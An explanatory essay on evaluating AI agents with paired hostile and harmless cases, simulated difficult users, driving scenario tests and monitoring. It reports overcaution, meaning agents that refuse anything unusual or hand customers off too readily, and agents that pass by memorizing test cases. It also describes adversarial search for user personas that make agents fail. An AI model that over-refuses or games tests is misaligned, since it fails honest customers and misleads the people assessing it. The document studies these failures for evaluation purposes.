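Tests need pairs of similar hostile and harmless cases because an agent can pass any number of hostile cases by refusing everything odd. Live red-teaming mostly supplies hostile cases and false-refusal test sets supply harmless ones, but the two are rarely similar enough to show whether an agent can tell them apart.

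Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that her parrot shouted at the courier until he left, and asks it to send her kettle to her sister's address instead. The test has a harmless version and a hostile one, and the customer's message is worded identically in both. In the harmless version, the order record shows a failed delivery, and the customer has sent presents to that address before. The agent passes if it sends the kettle after asking at most one question. In the hostile version, somebody has already signed for the kettle, and the account's password and email address changed that morning. The agent passes if it holds the kettle and calls the phone number that was on the account before the changes.

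The versions must differ in something the agent can discover in the record. Otherwise the agent would have to treat both customers alike, and the tester would have only one case, about what the agent's safe default should be.

Suppose the tester runs 50 variations of each version, changing the animal, the product and the customer's spelling. Three invented agents might do this:

| Agent | Sends the kettle to the thief | Refuses the honest customer | Right overall |
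|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusts everyone** | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |
| **Refuses anything odd** | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% |
| **Checks the record** | 3 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 92% |

The trusting agent and the refusing agent would get the same overall score, though they need opposite repairs. The score also depends on the mix of test cases. With nine hostile cases for every harmless one, an agent that refuses anything odd would score 90 percent. Testers should therefore report separately how often an agent grants hostile requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, then estimate how many errors each rate would produce in use. If one in 100 such requests is hostile, the agent that checks the record would lose about 6 kettles in 10,000 requests and wrongly refuse about 990 customers. The wrongful refusals are the more urgent problem unless the kettles are very expensive.

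Fifty runs are also few. An agent that never fails in 50 could still have a failure rate of nearly 6 percent.

### Simulated customers who ramble, snap and leave things out

Writing test cases by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have one language model play a difficult customer while another acts as the agent. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated customers who ask for services that don't exist, chat about other things, lose their temper or send half-finished messages. A separate program checks that each customer eventually provides everything the agent needs, so the customer's behavior doesn't make the task impossible.

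Chatty customers reduced success the most, by an average of 29 percent. They are also the closest to playful customers. They might ask for travel tips while booking a train, and they complain if the agent ignores the question. On booking tasks, the model Qwen3-235B fell from 78 percent success with cooperative customers to 57 percent with chatty ones. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate barely fell with any single habit, but it dropped from 93 to 76 percent when customers both chatted and sent incomplete messages. Every model apologized far more often to angry customers. Each apology used up one of the 30 steps allowed for the task, and the delay could make the customer angrier.

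The researchers left out eight tasks where the right answer was to hand the customer to a human, because agents handed over difficult customers too readily and would have passed for the wrong reason. They could instead have paired each of those tasks with one that the agent should finish itself.

*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 234 tasks. Each task had seven versions, one with a clear and cooperative user and six with users who were difficult in different ways. The table shows the percentage of tasks that three of the models completed.

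| User's behavior | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear and cooperative** | 44.0 | 44.9 | 44.4 |
| **Changes goals midway** | 41.5 | 37.2 | 41.5 |
| **Contradicts themselves** | 40.2 | 35.5 | 32.1 |
| **Gives too much information** | 38.5 | 37.6 | 35.9 |
| **Is impatient or hostile** | 37.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| **Mentions details that don't exist** | 35.5 | 32.1 | 30.3 |
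| **Leaves out details** | 24.8 | 28.6 | 24.8 |

GPT-5.4 had the best overall score, 37.3 percent. All three companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are out of date. The scoring was also strict, requiring the right actions in a permitted order, and the models failed more than half the tasks even with cooperative users. The drops within each column are more useful than the scores themselves. Rudeness lowered scores much less than vagueness did, so an agent that stays calm with angry customers may still be bad at working out what a vague one wants.

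Fixed scripts like these can miss a weakness that only one agent has. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, search for it instead. A language model reads transcripts of an agent's conversations, rewrites the simulated user's instructions to make the agent fail more often, and tries again. The search looks for

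$$\max_{u}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J_i(u_0) - J_i(u)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(u) \ge 1 - \varepsilon,$$

where $J_i(u)$ is the agent's average score on task $i$ with user $u$, $u_0$ is the ordinary simulated user, and $\rho(u)$ is the share of conversations in which the user keeps to the task's goal and facts. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is small. Without this condition, the search could succeed by producing a user who gives a false order number, much as an unrestricted kitchen adversary can win by standing in the doorway.

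On tasks that the search had never used, the resulting users lowered the scores of all seven agents in all four kinds of task, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. On phone-company support tasks, GPT-5.4's score fell from 81.5 to 56.2 percent. The most damaging fixed script from Shim's team lowered its score by 14.2 points, a little over half as much. People checked 150 of the failures and found an identifiable mistake by the agent in 143.

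The search found quite ordinary behaviors. Users gave little information, made one request at a time or didn't correct the agent's wrong assumptions. The results depend on which model plays the user. When a different model followed the same instructions, GPT-5.4's drop on the support tasks shrank from 25.3 points to less than 5. Testing with these simulated users can therefore reveal an agent's weaknesses, but it is a poor way to estimate how often real customers will trigger them.

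### Simulated people are too easy

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real people on tau-bench, a popular test where an agent handles airline and shop customers. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in its 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the same customers, reaching 77.8 percent with some.

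People were terser and less polite than the models simulating them. About 29 percent of people's messages were very short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's, and 15 percent were polite, compared with 49 percent. The models also tended to give a name, email address and order number all at once. More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator how real customers differ from simulated ones. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

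Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent as well as overestimate it. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that on tasks where an agent had failed every time with simulated shoppers, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated shoppers, it succeeded 39 percent of the time with people. Luck may explain some of this, since the researchers sorted the tasks after only five simulated attempts at each.

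Seshadri and colleagues also provide some evidence about who is harmed when an agent handles unfamiliar behavior badly. The agent succeeded on 51 percent of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people 55 and older, the rates were 52 and 33 percent, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. Tests with simulated shoppers also predicted the agent's performance less accurately for speakers of this dialect. Testing only with simulated users can therefore fail to show which people an agent serves worst.

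Developers can make simulated users more realistic. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that searches for instructions to make simulated users resemble people in recorded conversations. Human judges mistook these simulated users for people 80 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as ordinary ones. Agents that trained with them also had 23 percent more success with real people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares 24 simulators with real users and finds that combining two with complementary habits gets closer to real behavior than using either alone.

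A simulator that closely imitates typical people will rarely do anything bizarre, because typical people rarely do. Handwritten cases and cases found by search are better for learning how an agent fails, while realistic simulated users are better for estimating how often it will. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold.

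### Staged traffic

Driverless-car companies have long combined staged scenes with simulation. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* shows employees riding bicycles in a circle on a closed test course. The company then varies such scenes in simulation, for instance by adding a rider or making one cover 100 meters in two seconds, nearly five times as fast as the world's best sprinter. It also reruns real events in simulation. When a cyclist in Phoenix fell from the sidewalk into the road, the specialist at the wheel took over and stopped the car. A simulation indicated the car would have responded safely on its own.

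These tests need a standard for passing, since no driver could avoid every collision. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) uses scenarios where another road user creates the danger, and compares the car with a model of a sober driver who is watching the conflict develop. That standard is sensible for emergencies, but it covers only collisions and serious injuries, so a car that stopped for everyone near the curb could do very well. Each scenario where a man steps into the road therefore needs a matching one where he stands at the curb chatting, and there the car should keep going.

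Waymo can now also generate scenes that would be hard to stage, using a simulator called the Waymo World Model. Examples in Waymo (2026) include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture and a reckless driver leaving the road. *WOD-E2E* (2025) provides outside researchers with 4,021 recorded driving segments of situations that make up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving.

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built *Fail2Drive*, a set of 200 simulated routes with 17 kinds of scenario that the driving models had not met in training. The routes come in pairs, so the researchers could measure how much worse a model drove when something unfamiliar appeared. They used an expert program, which has information the models lack, to confirm that each route can be driven. The seven models they tested often relied on shortcuts learned in training and had no safe default to fall back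 on when those shortcuts failed.

### When several responses are reasonable

Knott and colleagues discarded situations where the right response was unclear. For example, if the kitchen partner is empty-handed, the agent could reasonably fetch either a dish or an onion. Leaving out such cases was acceptable for a first set of tests, but many of the situations that matter most in deployment are also unclear.

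A test that accepts only one right answer can give good judgment a low score. *WOD-E2E* points out that a common driving score heavily penalizes a car for leaving the road, even briefly to avoid an emergency. Yang and colleagues count it as a weakness when a model asks the user for a missing detail it could have inferred. That is fair for a restaurant booking, but asking may well be better before an irreversible payment.

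Automatic scores can also differ from the judgments of the people involved. In the conversations that Zhou and colleagues collected, people rated 71 percent of the officially failed tasks as successful, and a third of the officially successful ones as failed or only partly successful. Customers can misjudge success too, since someone may be delighted with a refund that the shop's rules forbid.

Testers can often agree more easily on which outcomes are unacceptable than on which response is best. In the kettle example, the agent could ask a question, hold the parcel for a day or call the customer. The tester can accept any of these and fail the agent only if it ships to the thief, accuses the customer or leaves an honest request unresolved after a set time.

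### When an agent has learned the test

Developers fix the failures that their tests reveal, so a high score may eventually mean only that the agent has learned those cases. Gerstenecker and colleagues warn that driving tests often reuse scenarios from training, so a model can pass by memorizing them.

Shim and colleagues trained a small model on conversations with cooperative customers, and it succeeded 61 percent of the time with customers who asked for nonexistent services. After training that included all four kinds of difficult customer in the study, its success rate with those who asked for nonexistent services rose to 86 percent. But they tested the model on the same four kinds it was trained on, so the results don't show how it would handle a fifth.

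Testers can check for memorization by keeping some kinds of odd behavior out of training and writing new cases for every release. If an agent passes 95 percent of the old cases and 70 percent of new cases of the same kinds, it has mostly learned the old cases. Training a new adversary against the finished agent is a harder test, and the Go programs defended against earlier attacks failed it.

### What monitoring adds

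Some failures are too rare for any test to find before release. Waymo runs 450,000 trips a week, so a failure that happens once in 100,000 trips would occur four or five times a week. A trial of 300 trips would have a 0.3 percent chance of including it.

Monitoring also shows how often each kind of odd behavior occurs, which tests can't show. If an agent fails 20 percent of its tests with customers who send half a message, and records show that one customer in 10,000 does this, the developer can expect about 20 failures per million customers. The developer can also turn each surprising incident into a new pair of test cases, one hostile and one harmless.

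The records will be biased if they include only complaints and crashes. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may leave without complaining, and a thief who succeeds won't report it. So someone has to review a random sample of sessions, including refusals and conversations that looked normal.

Monitoring detects a failure only after it has affected someone, so a developer should first release an agent to a small share of users and limit what it can do for them. If the first 10,000 interactions include no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.03 percent. That may be low enough for an agent that sells kettles, but not for one that drives a car.
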